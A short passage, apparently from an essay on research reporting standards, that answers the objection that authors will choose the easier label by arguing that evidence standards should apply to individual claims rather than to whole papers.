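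The third objection is that authors will choose the easier label. They surely will if the label decides which evidence they need, which is the best reason to apply standards to sentences instead of papers. An author who calls a paper descriptive but recommends the method would still have to meet the standard for claims of usefulness. Removing the recommendation makes the claim smaller, so it needs less evidence. If the author's employer later advertises the method as a safety tool, readers can find the paper's statement that nobody has tested it.
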